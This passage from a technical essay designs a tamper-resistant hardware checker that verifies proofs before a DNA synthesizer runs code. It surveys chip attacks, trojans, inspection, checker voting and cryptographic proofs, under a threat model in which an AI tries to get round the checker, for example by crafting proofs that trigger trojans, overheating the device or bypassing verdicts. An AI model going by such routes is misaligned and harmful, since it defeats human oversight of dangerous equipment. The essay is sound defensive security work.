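The 4758 was the first device to pass at Level 4, the highest level of the US government standard FIPS 140-1. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes the process. An independent laboratory had to try as many physical attacks as it could, and the card had to resist them all. The hardest question was how large a hole someone could be allowed to make without setting off the alarm. A card that detected every hole, however small, would have been impossible to build or test, so IBM, the laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) negotiated a specification based on the best drilling technology of the time. The certificate therefore depends on an assumption about drilling tools, which can improve.

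Level 4 also required a mathematical model of the software and a proof that it stayed secure. IBM could have written the proof by hand but used a mechanical prover, ACL2, because systems that look correct to people often turn out to be flawed. The model had to include power failures and tamper responses, which can interrupt a program at any point. The full documentation came to almost 1,000 pages, and Smith and colleagues compare the software proof alone to more than two doctoral theses.

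NIST's *Certificate #35* covers the hardware and the two lowest layers of software, which manage security and load other programs. When IBM added its operating system, NIST's *Certificate #121* rated the combination at Level 4 for physical security but only Level 3 overall. A buyer who heard that the card was "Level 4" might have assumed the rating covered everything running on it.

### The 2001 attack through the command interface

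In November 2001, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of the University of Cambridge published an attack that extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. Banks used the card with IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) software, which protected the keys used for cash-machine PINs. According to the university, a dishonest employee needed about 20 minutes with the device, permission to combine parts of keys, and a $995 circuit board that searched for a key for about two days.

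The attack used permitted commands in a sequence that the designers had not foreseen. A DES key has 56 bits, so an attacker who wants one particular key must expect to try about half of the $2^{56}$ possibilities. If he can make the card use 16,384 different keys and needs to find only one, the search shrinks to roughly

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{14}} = 2^{42},$$

or about four trillion tries. The banks' important keys used triple DES, which applies DES three times with two different halves of a longer key. But the software also accepted long keys whose two halves were the same, which are no stronger than ordinary DES. It would encrypt a strong key under one of these weak ones and hand over the result. Anyone who had found the weak key could then read the strong one.

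Clayton and Bond explain in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that an earlier, theoretical version of the attack ignored how banks work. They had to collect the data in one short session and finish the search within days, before anyone noticed. IBM changed the software in February 2002 so that it no longer exports strong keys under weak ones and no single person can both alter a key and approve it. Arnold (2002), writing from IBM to a security mailing list, said nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

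The attack involved no physical intrusion for the enclosure to detect. A proof that the circuit matched its specification would not have stopped it either, because the specification allowed every command the attack used. A checker is safer in this respect because it needs far fewer commands. It accepts a program with a proof, returns a verdict, and never has to export a secret key. The commands that update its specification and firmware need the same scrutiny as the proof checker, because those are the ones an AI could try to combine in unexpected ways.

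### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for most of its requirements. Its four levels set these demands for physical security:

| Level | What the device must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover or door, and either sensors or tests for abnormal temperature and voltage |
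| 4 | Intrusion sensing on every side with immediate erasure, sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against induced faults |

Only Level 4 comes close to what a checker in a hostile laboratory needs, and even its tests omit a good deal. The international standard has a section on attacks that measure power use or radio emissions, but NIST had approved no tests for them when the programme began, so certificates usually mark that section as not applicable. The testing laboratory checks whether the module keeps its secrets and follows its documented rules, but not whether an application's rules are sensible. A module could pass even if its proof checker accepted invalid proofs, or if someone had added an implant to the chip before the manufacturer closed the cover.

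### A key that exists only while the cover is whole

The 4758 stores its key all the time, so it needs a battery and a circuit that is always on. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences whenever the device needs it, so the key isn't stored in the device while the power is off.

*Design and Implementation of the AEGIS Single-Chip Secure Processor*, by Suh, O'Donnell and colleagues, describes a processor developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses this idea. Its circuit sends two signals down two paths of equal length. At each of 64 stages, one bit of the input determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. The output is 1 if the top signal arrives first and 0 otherwise. Both paths have the same design, so random variation in the finished chip determines which signal arrives first.

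In tests, two chips gave different outputs for the same input 23% of the time, while a single chip's output changed between repeats only 0.7% of the time. Changing the temperature from 20 to 70 °C raised that error rate to 4.8%. These error rates are low enough to recognise a chip but too high to produce a key, which has to be exactly the same every time. If each of 128 bits is wrong with probability 0.7%, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is $0.993^{128}$, or about 41%. At 4.8%, it falls to about 0.2%.

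Error correction solves this problem. When the device first starts, it reads a response $R$, chooses a random codeword $c$ from an error-correcting code, and openly stores $h = R \oplus c$, where $\oplus$ compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A later, slightly different reading $R'$ gives

$$h \oplus R' = c \oplus (R \oplus R').$$

This is the codeword $c$ with errors only where the two readings disagree. If there are few enough errors, the decoder recovers $c$, and the device computes its key from $c$. The stored value reveals some information about the response, so the response must have many more bits than the key.

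Suh and colleagues argued that measuring the delays inside such a circuit would be extremely hard, because an attacker would have to remove layers of metal without changing the delays. But in 2014, Shahin Tajik and colleagues measured the delays in such a circuit from the back of the chip, by recording the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. A PUF on the chip also doesn't protect the other chips on the circuit board.

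In 2018, Vincent Immler and colleagues described a PUF built into the enclosure rather than the chip. The enclosure is an envelope with a fine mesh of electrodes that wraps around a whole circuit board. At start-up, a circuit inside checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the capacitances between electrodes, which vary slightly from one envelope to the next, and derives from them a key that decrypts the device's software. Drilling through the envelope damages electrodes and changes the capacitances. If the damage causes more errors than the decoder can correct, the circuit can no longer derive the key, even if the device had no power when the damage occurred.

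Their 2019 version is a cover that manufacturers can make with the ordinary process for flexible circuit boards. Immler and colleagues reported statistics for 115 covers and tested the design with physical attacks and environmental changes. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2, one level below the 4758's rating.

For a checker, the key from the cover would encrypt the signing key. The device would then need no battery, which would make it easier to ship and store. It would still have to respond quickly to an intrusion while running, because the signing key is then in working memory. The decoder also has to tolerate changes from heat and ageing, so any damage that causes fewer errors than those changes will go unnoticed.

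### A sensor die on the back of the chip

A mesh around the circuit board protects the back of the chip only until someone gets through the mesh. In November 2026, AMD announced a family of chips called Versal TR with protection built into the package. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second silicon die, full of sensors, to the entire back of the main one. The chip refuses to start if someone has tampered with the sensor die or removed it. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

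TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* notes that the French research institute CEA-Leti showed a shield for the back of a chip in 2017, and that cost has held such designs back. AMD's main contribution would be to sell one as a standard part. AMD mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies without explaining it. This may mean that each sensor die works only with the die it was paired with, so an attacker can't substitute another.

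AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection applies only to specified methods of attack, which it lists in documents that the product page does not link to. Nobody outside the company can test the chips until samples arrive. A running checker has to erase its key at once if it is attacked, because refusing to start protects only a device that was off during the attack. The press release does not describe such a response.

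In 2025, K. Mitard, S. K. Monfared and colleagues published an attack called Chypnosis, which drops a chip's supply voltage very quickly. The clock stops and the alarm circuits fail before they can respond, but the memory keeps its contents, which the attacker can then read with optical or electrical measurements. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists the existing Versal chips among those the company was investigating. Versal TR adds a second detector for sudden voltage changes, which may or may not be fast enough to catch this attack. The 4758's erasing circuit looks better suited to this problem because it has its own battery and doesn't depend on the processor's clock.

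A Versal TR chip would bring other risks, because it contains several processors and AI engines that a checker doesn't need. Its programmable logic could hold a small verified processor, but designers would have to show that nothing else on the chip can interfere with that processor.

### Heat, cables, batteries and false alarms

Potting that keeps an intruder out also keeps heat in. Suppose the heat has to pass through 5 millimetres of ordinary epoxy over an area of 100 square centimetres. Epoxy conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so each watt raises the temperature inside by

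$$\frac{0.005}{0.2 \times 0.01} = 2.5\ \text{°C}.$$

A 5-watt processor would run about 12 degrees warmer, which is tolerable. A 300-watt server processor would in theory run 750 degrees warmer, so it would fail long before that. Designers can use potting that conducts heat better, but heat is still one of the main reasons a small checker is easier to enclose than an AI accelerator. They must also make sure no submission, however long, can heat the processor enough to set off the alarm, or an AI could disable the checker with a difficult proof.

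Every wire that crosses the enclosure gives an attacker a way to inject a fault or pick up a signal. IBM ran a thin, flat cable out between the folds of the mesh to avoid an opening for a connector, and filtered the power supply so that changes in power use would reveal less. A checker needs only power and a slow data link. At 10 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte proof takes about 13 minutes to arrive, which is acceptable if the checker examines each program once.

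The 4758 loses its secrets if the battery runs out or someone replaces it carelessly. IBM created each card's first key at the factory, because an attacker could have intercepted a card shipped without one. From then on, the card had to stay within its safe temperature range, even during winter shipping. Smith and Weingart write that they chose security over ease of distribution.

A card that erased its key in a false alarm, because of cold for example, looks the same as one that someone opened, altered and closed again. A manufacturer that revives both may return a compromised device to service. Smith and Weingart wanted a way to revive cards after false alarms because the cards were expensive. For a checker, it is safer to scrap the device and install another. The old key doesn't need to be recovered, because each checker generates its own and the synthesizer only needs the new public key.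 Technicians need to protect the installation of that key, because an attacker who got the synthesizer to accept his own key could bypass the checker.

The policy makes deliberate false alarms more harmful to the owner. An attacker who can't read the key can still set off the alarm by drilling a hole, and an AI that had taken over a building's cooling system might be able to overheat the room. The 4758's graded response limits the damage from overheating, since moderate heat only stops the processor until it cools. A spare checker in another room would also help if the synthesizer already knew its public key. These measures shorten the interruption but can't prevent it.

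### Towards a proof that the sensors will respond

Smith and Weingart wrote in 1998 that no provably tamper-proof system existed, and they described physical security as a race between defenders and attackers. Tegmark and Omohundro want to end the race with formal models of tamper detection. They imagine a device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would specify which readings should make the device warn other devices and which should make it erase its secrets. In some places, detecting an intrusion would also trigger the destruction of dangerous chemicals or biological samples. They also call for a formal theory of sensors that could be used to calculate how much confidence several independent readings justify when an attacker may have falsified one of them.

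IBM's proof for the 4758 covered what the software does when an alarm or a power failure interrupts it, but not whether an intrusion would cause an alarm.

Cryptographers have proved theorems about attackers who probe a circuit. In 2003, Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner considered someone who can read any $t$ wires at a time. Their method splits each secret bit $s$ into $t+1$ random-looking shares:

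$$s = s_0 \oplus s_1 \oplus \dots \oplus s_t$$

A secret $s$ can be split into shares so that any $t$ of them are completely random and reveal nothing about $s$. "Private Circuits" (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) showed how a circuit can calculate with the shares without ever combining them, though this makes the circuit larger by a factor of roughly $t^2$. "Private Circuits II" (2006), which added Manoj Prabhakaran as a coauthor, extended the theory to attackers who can also change a limited number of wires in each clock cycle. Its circuit erases itself when it detects such a change, so the paper already provides a formal model of tamper response.

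These theorems depend on the limit $t$, which assumes that an attacker can fit only so many needles onto a chip. In 2021, Thilo Krachenfels and colleagues used a laser to image the state of all the registers in a circuit at once, through the back of the chip, and extracted complete keys from circuits with this kind of protection. The theorems' mathematics was correct, but an attacker with that equipment was not bound by the limit.

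The mesh formula is also a small theorem about detection, and it has similar gaps. It assumes a straight hole, and it does not cover an attacker who finds a conductor and connects a bypass around the place he wants to cut. IBM addressed this by making the conductors hard to find, which is good engineering but difficult to express as a mathematical bound.

What seems to be missing is a model that connects physical actions to sensor readings for a complete device. For a class of attacks $A$, it would have to establish that

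$$\forall a \in A: \quad t_{\text{sense}}(a) + t_{\text{erase}}(a) < t_{\text{reach}}(a).$$

Tegmark and Omohundro want $A$ to contain every physically possible attack. A first result could cover only one enclosure and straight drilling, at temperatures where the memory erases reliably. Even this result would need measured limits on how fast a drill can advance, how much each conductor varies, and how long the memory holds its contents without power.

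## Trusting the manufactured chip

A tamper-sensing cover protects the chip inside it even if someone altered that chip before the cover went on. A proof about the circuit applies only to its design. An altered chip could pass every test and still accept one particular program that makes a pathogen. Anyone who relies on a checker therefore needs evidence that its chip matches the proven design.

### From the design files to the laboratory

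Design software turns a circuit's register-transfer-level description into gates and then into a layout, which engineers store as a GDS file. The layout requires the factory's process design kit, which contains ready-made gates and the rules for placing them. The factory prints the layout onto silicon layer by layer, and other companies package and test the chips. *ZTEE*, a paper by Flashbots, a research group from the Ethereum blockchain community, estimates that up to ten parties may get access to a chip during these last steps.

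| Stage | What happens | What someone could change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | Engineers write the register-transfer-level code | Add a hidden command, such as one that releases the key |
| Gates and layout | Design software produces the gates and their shapes | Add gates after the engineers have finished their proof |
| Fabrication | The factory prints the layout | Add a small circuit in empty space, or alter the material of existing transistors |
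| Packaging and testing | Other companies enclose and test the chip | Swap it for a lookalike, or leave a test connection active |
| Key creation | The chip receives or generates its secret key | Keep a copy of the key, or make it guessable |
| Delivery | Couriers and resellers handle the device | Replace the device, or add parts around the chip |

Proofs and equivalence checks can expose the changes listed in the first two rows, as long as engineers run them on the final files sent to the factory. For the later rows, someone has to examine the physical device or limit who can touch it.

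The key needs its own protection because stealing it leaves no mark on the chip. Manufacturers often create the key outside the chip and write it in, so whoever creates it can keep a copy. Flashbots rejects this method and prefers to combine a random number generator on the chip, storage that only the generator can write to, and a physical unclonable function. The generator can create the key after the chip reaches its user, so nobody who handled the chip earlier could have copied the key.

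IBM instead created the 4758's first key at the factory, to guard against interception during delivery. A checker could use both methods. Technicians would use an identity key created at the factory to confirm that they received the same device that left it, and the device would generate its signing key only when they install it.

The random number generator is still a target. In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni and colleagues described a way to weaken one by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. The wiring stays the same, and the output still passes standard statistical tests. If such a change left only $2^{32}$ possible signing keys, an attacker who could compute 50,000 public keys a second would need about a day to try them all against the checker's public key, which isn't secret.

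### How a hardware trojan works

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2016 example in which Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan made a working processor with a trojan about as small as a single gate. The Michigan team assumed that the attacker works at the factory and has only the chip's layout.

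Their trigger was a capacitor, a component that stores charge. It gained a little charge each time a nearby wire switched, and the charge slowly leaked away. Suppose that each switch adds an amount $a$, and that the capacitor keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its charge until the next one. If the switching continues, the charge levels off at

$$a + \lambda a + \lambda^2 a + \dots = \frac{a}{1-\lambda}.$$

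For $\lambda = 0.99$ this is $100a$. If the wire switches a tenth as often, the capacitor keeps only $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of its charge each time, and the total levels off at about $10a$. A trigger set at $50a$ fires after 69 switches at the faster rate but never at the slower one. Ordinary programs did not switch the chosen wire often enough to fire the Michigan trojan, but a program written for the purpose did. The payload then flipped the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges.

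Like Rowhammer, this attack uses permitted digital operations to produce an analog effect that the digital model leaves out, so simulating the gates would not reveal it. In a checker, the payload could flip the one-bit flag that the processor sets after comparing the stored verdict with the accept pattern. The AI writes the proofs that the checker reads, so it might be able to write one that makes the right wire switch quickly.

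*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker can keep a chip's trojan small by putting the difficult part of the trigger in the model the chip runs. The researchers changed at most three artificial neurons in an image-recognition model so that they gave unusually high values whenever a small square appeared in the picture. The model alone still classified such pictures correctly. The altered chip monitored a few bits of those neurons' values and, when the values were high enough, added a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

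With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded every time. Without the altered chip, the model classified at most 0.6% of the marked pictures as the attacker chose, so an inspector who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware detection tests on the trojan they call undetectable. They argue that it is too small to stand out from normal variation between chips. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* puts the extra area at around a tenth of a percent at most. It also notes that on one of the three accelerator designs, the trojan increased power use by about one percent to a few percent, which a careful tester might notice.

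A checker contains no neural network, but an AI that submits programs to it has the same advantage as the attacker who prepares the model. The AI can put an elaborate signal into a proof, and the trojan only has to detect a few bits of the result. Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit pattern, trying every pattern at a rate of a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

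Swarup Bhunia, one of the study's co-authors, told Help Net Security that a defence would have to look for malicious changes in the finished silicon and also watch for abnormal behaviour while the system runs. For a checker, that means comparing the chip with its layout and monitoring its behaviour, for example by comparing its verdicts with those of other checkers.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

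In 2023, Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium ran the best public test of such comparisons. They used four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean smaller transistors). They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team made small changes to the design files. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for places where the images differed from the files.

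They found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older generations of chip. The three they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of gates. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million gates, few enough for a person to check each image. These results suggest that a checker's designers should choose an older manufacturing process, since a checker doesn't need to be fast.

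The comparison destroys the chip, because the laboratory has to strip it down to photograph it. Destroying one chip can still expose a trojan added through the masks, the templates the factory uses to print each layer, because every chip made from those masks has the same trojan. But if someone swapped a single chip in a batch of 100 during packaging, and the laboratory destroys 20 at random, there is an 80% chance that the altered chip is among the 80 that remain. The installed chip therefore needs a nondestructive inspection.

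Changes to dopants are also hard to detect, because the 2023 method compares shapes. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron or ion beam can make differences in doping visible, but this takes more work and also requires opening the chip. Comparing chips with each other instead of with a layout doesn't reveal altered masks, because every chip made from them has the same alteration.

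### Infrared inspection

In March 2023, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang introduced IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), a way to inspect a chip without damaging it. An infrared camera with a microscope photographs the circuit through the bare back of the chip while it is mounted on its circuit board.

The images are much coarser than an electron microscope's. A normal lens can't separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, here about 500 nanometres, and a modern chip's transistors are far smaller than that. But large structures show up clearly. In bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023), Huang lists structures that an attacker would find hard to hide, such as an added block of memory or extra drivers for sending signals off the chip. He thinks the method would probably also show that someone had regenerated a whole area of logic. He notes that without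 any view of the silicon, it is hard to tell even whether the entire chip is a clone.

In a May 2026 post on his blog bunniestudios, Huang applied the method to the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip whose register-transfer-level code is public. The number of memory blocks in the image matched the number in the code. Such a match is useful for a checker because erasing its memory protects the key only if no hidden memory holds a copy. At 22 nanometres, one bit of static memory takes roughly 0.1 square micrometres, so a hidden kilobyte would cover a square about 29 micrometres wide, dozens of times the width of the smallest visible detail.

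But a signing key has only 256 bits, and the infrared images can't show single memory cells. Huang considers whether an attacker could scatter a few bytes across the chip. A gate-sized trojan like the one from Michigan would also be invisible. Infrared inspection is therefore good evidence against a swapped chip or a large addition, but detecting a small addition requires destructively comparing other chips made from the same masks. Neither method reliably detects a small change made to only one chip.

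Technicians also have to inspect the chip before they seal the enclosure, because potting hides the back of the chip, as does a sensor die like the one AMD plans for Versal TR. Whoever seals the device could still swap the chip after the inspection, so someone independent should watch both steps.

### Open designs with closed layouts

An outside inspector can compare a chip with its layout only if the maker releases the layout, and even the makers of the best-known open security chips don't. Google and several partners started OpenTitan, a project to develop a chip that holds keys and checks a computer's firmware at startup. According to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, OpenTitan launched in 2018 as the first open-source design of its kind, and open silicon is entering production in consumer devices in 2026. According to Flashbots, OpenTitan publishes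 enough for outsiders to look for bugs and leaks, but keeps the layout closed so that factories can make the chip with a better process.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a security block that other companies can build into their data-centre processors. It gives the processor an identity, measures its firmware and signs attestations. The block's code is public, but the rest of the processor's design usually isn't. The processor's maker also supplies the fuses and memory that the block depends on, and controls the layout of the whole chip. An auditor who reads all of Caliptra's code therefore still can't tell whether the finished processor has another connection to Caliptra's keys.

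Companies keep chip layouts secret mostly for commercial reasons. A layout reveals details of the factory's process design kit, so a confidentiality agreement usually forbids the chip's designer to publish it. Flashbots adds that designs get credit for being secret under Common Criteria, a widely used scheme for certifying secure hardware. Huang complains on bunniestudios that makers of security chips give users no way to inspect the chips, so users can't tell a real one from a fake. He built his own password device, Precursor, around an FPGA instead, though that made it expensive. An FPGA also makes a targeted trojan harder to plant, because the factory doesn't know which part of the chip will later hold the key.

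### The wallet implants and Buterin's proposal

In October 2026, thieves emptied hundreds of cryptocurrency accounts whose owners had bought hardware wallets, small devices that keep secret keys away from ordinary computers. Ledger, the French manufacturer, found an unauthorised circuit board inside an affected device. The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports Ledger's finding that the board captured the 24-word recovery phrase during setup and sent it over a mobile network. Anyone with that phrase can rebuild the wallet's keys on another device. All the cases Ledger had confirmed by then involved a reseller in Southeast Asia. Outside researchers put the losses at 86 to 93 million dollars, but Ledger had not verified this.

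Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports that Mark Karpelès, who once ran the Mt. Gox exchange, said his altered wallet arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's test for genuine devices. The test examined the security chip, which was real and untouched by the implant. The implant monitored the screen instead. Attestation has the same gap, because a valid report from a chip does not show what else is on the circuit board.

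A checker should be immune to this theft because it never displays its key or exports a backup. An implant could still tamper with the link between the checker and the synthesizer. Ledger is reviewing its sales channels and its protection against tampering, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack, Ledger to review*. Better packaging would help against a dishonest reseller, but not against tampering that happened before the device was packaged.

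Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, expects attackers to later replace the chip itself with a near-identical one. He discussed the problem on 26 November 2026 in an essay titled "A Shallow Dive into Open-source Chip Design". According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*, his main argument is that someone with the published code can make another chip that does the same job, but can't use the code to inspect an existing chip, because the code doesn't contain the chip's geometry. Buterin therefore wants makers to publish their layout files, a position he sums up as "Not your silicon, not your keys" (quoted in Мінфін's *Чипи можуть красти криптовалюту непомітно*, 2026).

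He doesn't expect ordinary buyers to inspect chips. Specialist auditors, journalists and civil groups would do most of the inspecting, using infrared images to find large changes and slower, sometimes destructive methods to find subtle ones. He would like to see a market for transparent chips develop alongside the market for fast ones.

A few factories already offer open process design kits, mostly for 130- and 180-nanometre chips, and Buterin considers about 25 nanometres a realistic long-term goal. SkyWater still describes its 130-nanometre kit, one of the best known, as an experimental preview. Flashbots estimates that a chip made at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and be 5 to 10 times worse in power or speed. Ordinary wallets and connected devices need the smaller process more than a checker does. At 25 nanometres, inspectors would also be working at about the scale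 where the 2023 team missed three changes. But larger features make a chip easier to probe with lab equipment, so a chip made with an older process depends more on its enclosure for protection.

### A computer without a microprocessor

*Dauug|36*, by Marc Abel of Wright State University in Ohio, describes a computer with no microprocessor, FPGA or custom chip. People could solder it together from simple parts and inspect it with an ordinary microscope. Every part must already be on sale for other uses, and at least two manufacturers must make it, so a saboteur at a parts factory wouldn't know where a given part was going.

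Most of the logic consists of small memory chips that act as lookup tables. For example, a memory with eight address lines has 256 entries, enough to store the sum of every pair of 4-bit numbers. The circuit uses the two numbers as the address and reads out their sum. By combining such tables, the machine can handle 36-bit numbers. Electrical simulations indicate that it carries out at least 16 million instructions a second. If checking a large proof library takes a billion instructions, the machine would need about a minute, which is fast enough for a device that examines each program once.

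As of the 2024 description, Abel had not finished or manufactured the circuit board, and the clock distribution and input-output system were also incomplete. The tables also need protection, because someone who alters one can make the machine add wrongly. Abel treats physical tamper resistance as a separate problem. It would be hard to achieve here because every connection between parts is large enough to reach with a probe, and the enclosure would have to cover the whole board. The design reduces the risk of tampering at the factory but makes the finished machine easier to tamper with, so it suits a guarded building but not a hostile customer's laboratory.

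### Voting among checkers from different makers

If nobody can be sure that one chip is clean, the synthesizer can require signatures from several. Suppose three makers each supply a checker, and each checker wrongly accepts a bad program with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability of a wrong acceptance is 0.000298 if any two acceptances are enough, and $0.01^3 = 0.000001$ if all three are required. Requiring all three also makes the synthesizer more likely to reject a safe program. If each checker independently rejects a safe program with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one does so is $1 - 0.99^3 = 0.029701$.

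| Rule | Wrongly accepts a bad program | Wrongly rejects a safe program |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.029701 |

The unanimous rule suits a DNA synthesizer because a wrong rejection only delays an order. Staff can investigate three rejections in a hundred, as long as they don't respond by lowering the threshold to two.

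These figures depend almost entirely on independence. Suppose a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from a flaw that all three share, such as the same mistake in the definition of an instruction. The shared flaw then passes a bad program with probability 0.001, and the unanimous rule gives

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times (0.009)^3 \approx 0.001.$$

That is a thousand times higher than the table's figure. If the checkers share every flaw, the probability goes back to 0.01 and the other two checkers add nothing.

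There is good evidence that independent teams make related mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different programmers get those same parts wrong.

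An attacker doesn't need the checkers to share a flaw. One proof by Ramana Kumar exploited different bugs in Lean's main kernel and nanoda. The 0.01 in the calculation should therefore be read as the chance that a checker has a flaw the AI can find, not the chance that it accepts a random invalid proof. The owner learns nothing new by resubmitting the same program, but the AI can adjust its proof after each rejection.

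Different makers also share suppliers. A handful of companies sell nearly all professional chip-design software, so three rival designs may be laid out with the same program, and the same factory may make all three chips. The makers should use different factories and design tools where they can, and different proof checkers. They can't use different specifications, because the checkers must all test for the same thing. If the specification's hazard list omits a pathogen, all three will accept a program that makes it.

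When checkers disagree, a referee can quickly find out which one is wrong. Each checker records its state after every step. The referee compares the records at the halfway point, then repeats the comparison within the half where they diverged. A run of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons, after which a person can examine the one disputed step. This works as long as at least one checker works correctly. The synthesizer stays idle in the meantime.

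### Cryptographic proofs of computation

Inspection and voting both aim to establish that particular chips are trustworthy. Cryptographic proofs instead let people check the result of a computation without trusting the machine that performed it. The machine attaches a short proof to its answer, and anyone can verify the proof on their own computer, usually in milliseconds to seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews this technique.

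For the synthesizer, an ordinary server would run the proof checker on a program $P$ and a formal proof $\pi$ that $P$ meets the specification. The server would then produce a cryptographic proof that the checker accepted $\pi$, so the synthesizer's firmware doesn't have to read $\pi$, which might be gigabytes long. A trojan in the server can block the cryptographic proof but can't forge one. The server also has no signing key to steal.

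To make such a proof, the server first expresses the computation as a large set of equations. It then fixes all the intermediate values with a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. Many systems combine the equations into a claim that a very long sum has a certain value, and check the claim with a method called sumcheck. Take a tiny sum of four terms, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1:

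$$g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, \qquad 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.$$

The server adds up over $y$ only, which gives $g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 5x + 3$. The verifier confirms that the values at $x=0$ and $x=1$, 3 and 8, add up to 11. If the server falsely claims that the sum is 12, it must send a different line, such as $6x + 3$, whose two values add up to 12. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and asks the server to justify the line's value at $r$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if $r$ comes from about $10^{18}$ possible numbers, the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at $r$. The next round exposes the error in the same way, by removing $y$. A sum of $2^n$ terms needs $n$ rounds, so 30 rounds cover about a billion terms.

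In practice, a hash function usually supplies the random numbers, so the server can produce the whole proof without exchanging messages with the checker. But in 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that for one popular kind of system, an attacker who can choose the computation can construct one for which a false result passes. A checker would always run the same proof-checking program, which leaves an attacker less freedom, but its designers would still have to rule out this kind of attack.

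Making the proofs is expensive, particularly for AI models. The figures that Xia and colleagues collected come from different machines and security levels, so they allow only rough comparisons:

- One pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) took just over 13 minutes to prove on one graphics processor. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.
- One fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters took two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.
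- One company claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the first result, with a larger model on a newer processor, but the claim comes from a company blog post without peer review.

Only the proof checker's run needs a cryptographic proof, not the AI model's computation, because the formal proof's validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it. If the thousandfold slowdown applied here too, a one-minute run would take about 17 hours to prove. That would be acceptable for a program that the synthesizer will use for months, but too slow for approving individual orders.

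Xia and colleagues contrast the cryptographic method with secure enclaves, which are fast but require trust in the chip's maker. The cryptographic method still needs some trusted hardware, because the synthesizer needs a chip to verify the proof, and a trojan in that chip could make it accept any proof, even a false one. But the chip can be small and doesn't need to hold a secret, and people elsewhere can verify the same proof on as many different machines as they like.

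A valid proof also certifies only the computation that its equations describe. If the equations leave out the version of the specification, a proof of acceptance under an outdated version will still verify. A proof that a particular AI model produced a DNA sequence doesn't show that the sequence is harmless. A cryptographic proof also can't physically keep a valve closed, so it doesn't secure the synthesizer's service port.

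## From verdict to action: running the checked code and blocking the rest

A checker's verdict protects people only if the machine it guards cannot run without an acceptance. The simplest way to install a checker would be to connect it to the laboratory's computer, which would send it each program with its proof, receive a signed verdict, and start the DNA synthesizer only after an acceptance. But an AI that has taken over the computer could ignore a rejection, or skip the checker and send commands straight to the pumps. The synthesizer would then build the hazardous sequence even if the proof checker, the chip and the enclosure all worked.

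The decision therefore has to happen in a part that the AI cannot reprogram, and as close as possible to the parts that do the physical work.

| Where the verdict takes effect | An AI that controls the laboratory's computer | A person with tools in the room |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's computer | Ignores the verdict | Ignores the verdict |
| The synthesizer's firmware | Needs a bug in the firmware or an open service port | Can replace the control board |
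| Sealed circuits that drive the valves | Needs a bug in those circuits | Has to get through the seal or replace the valves and their circuits |

### Loading exactly what the checker accepted

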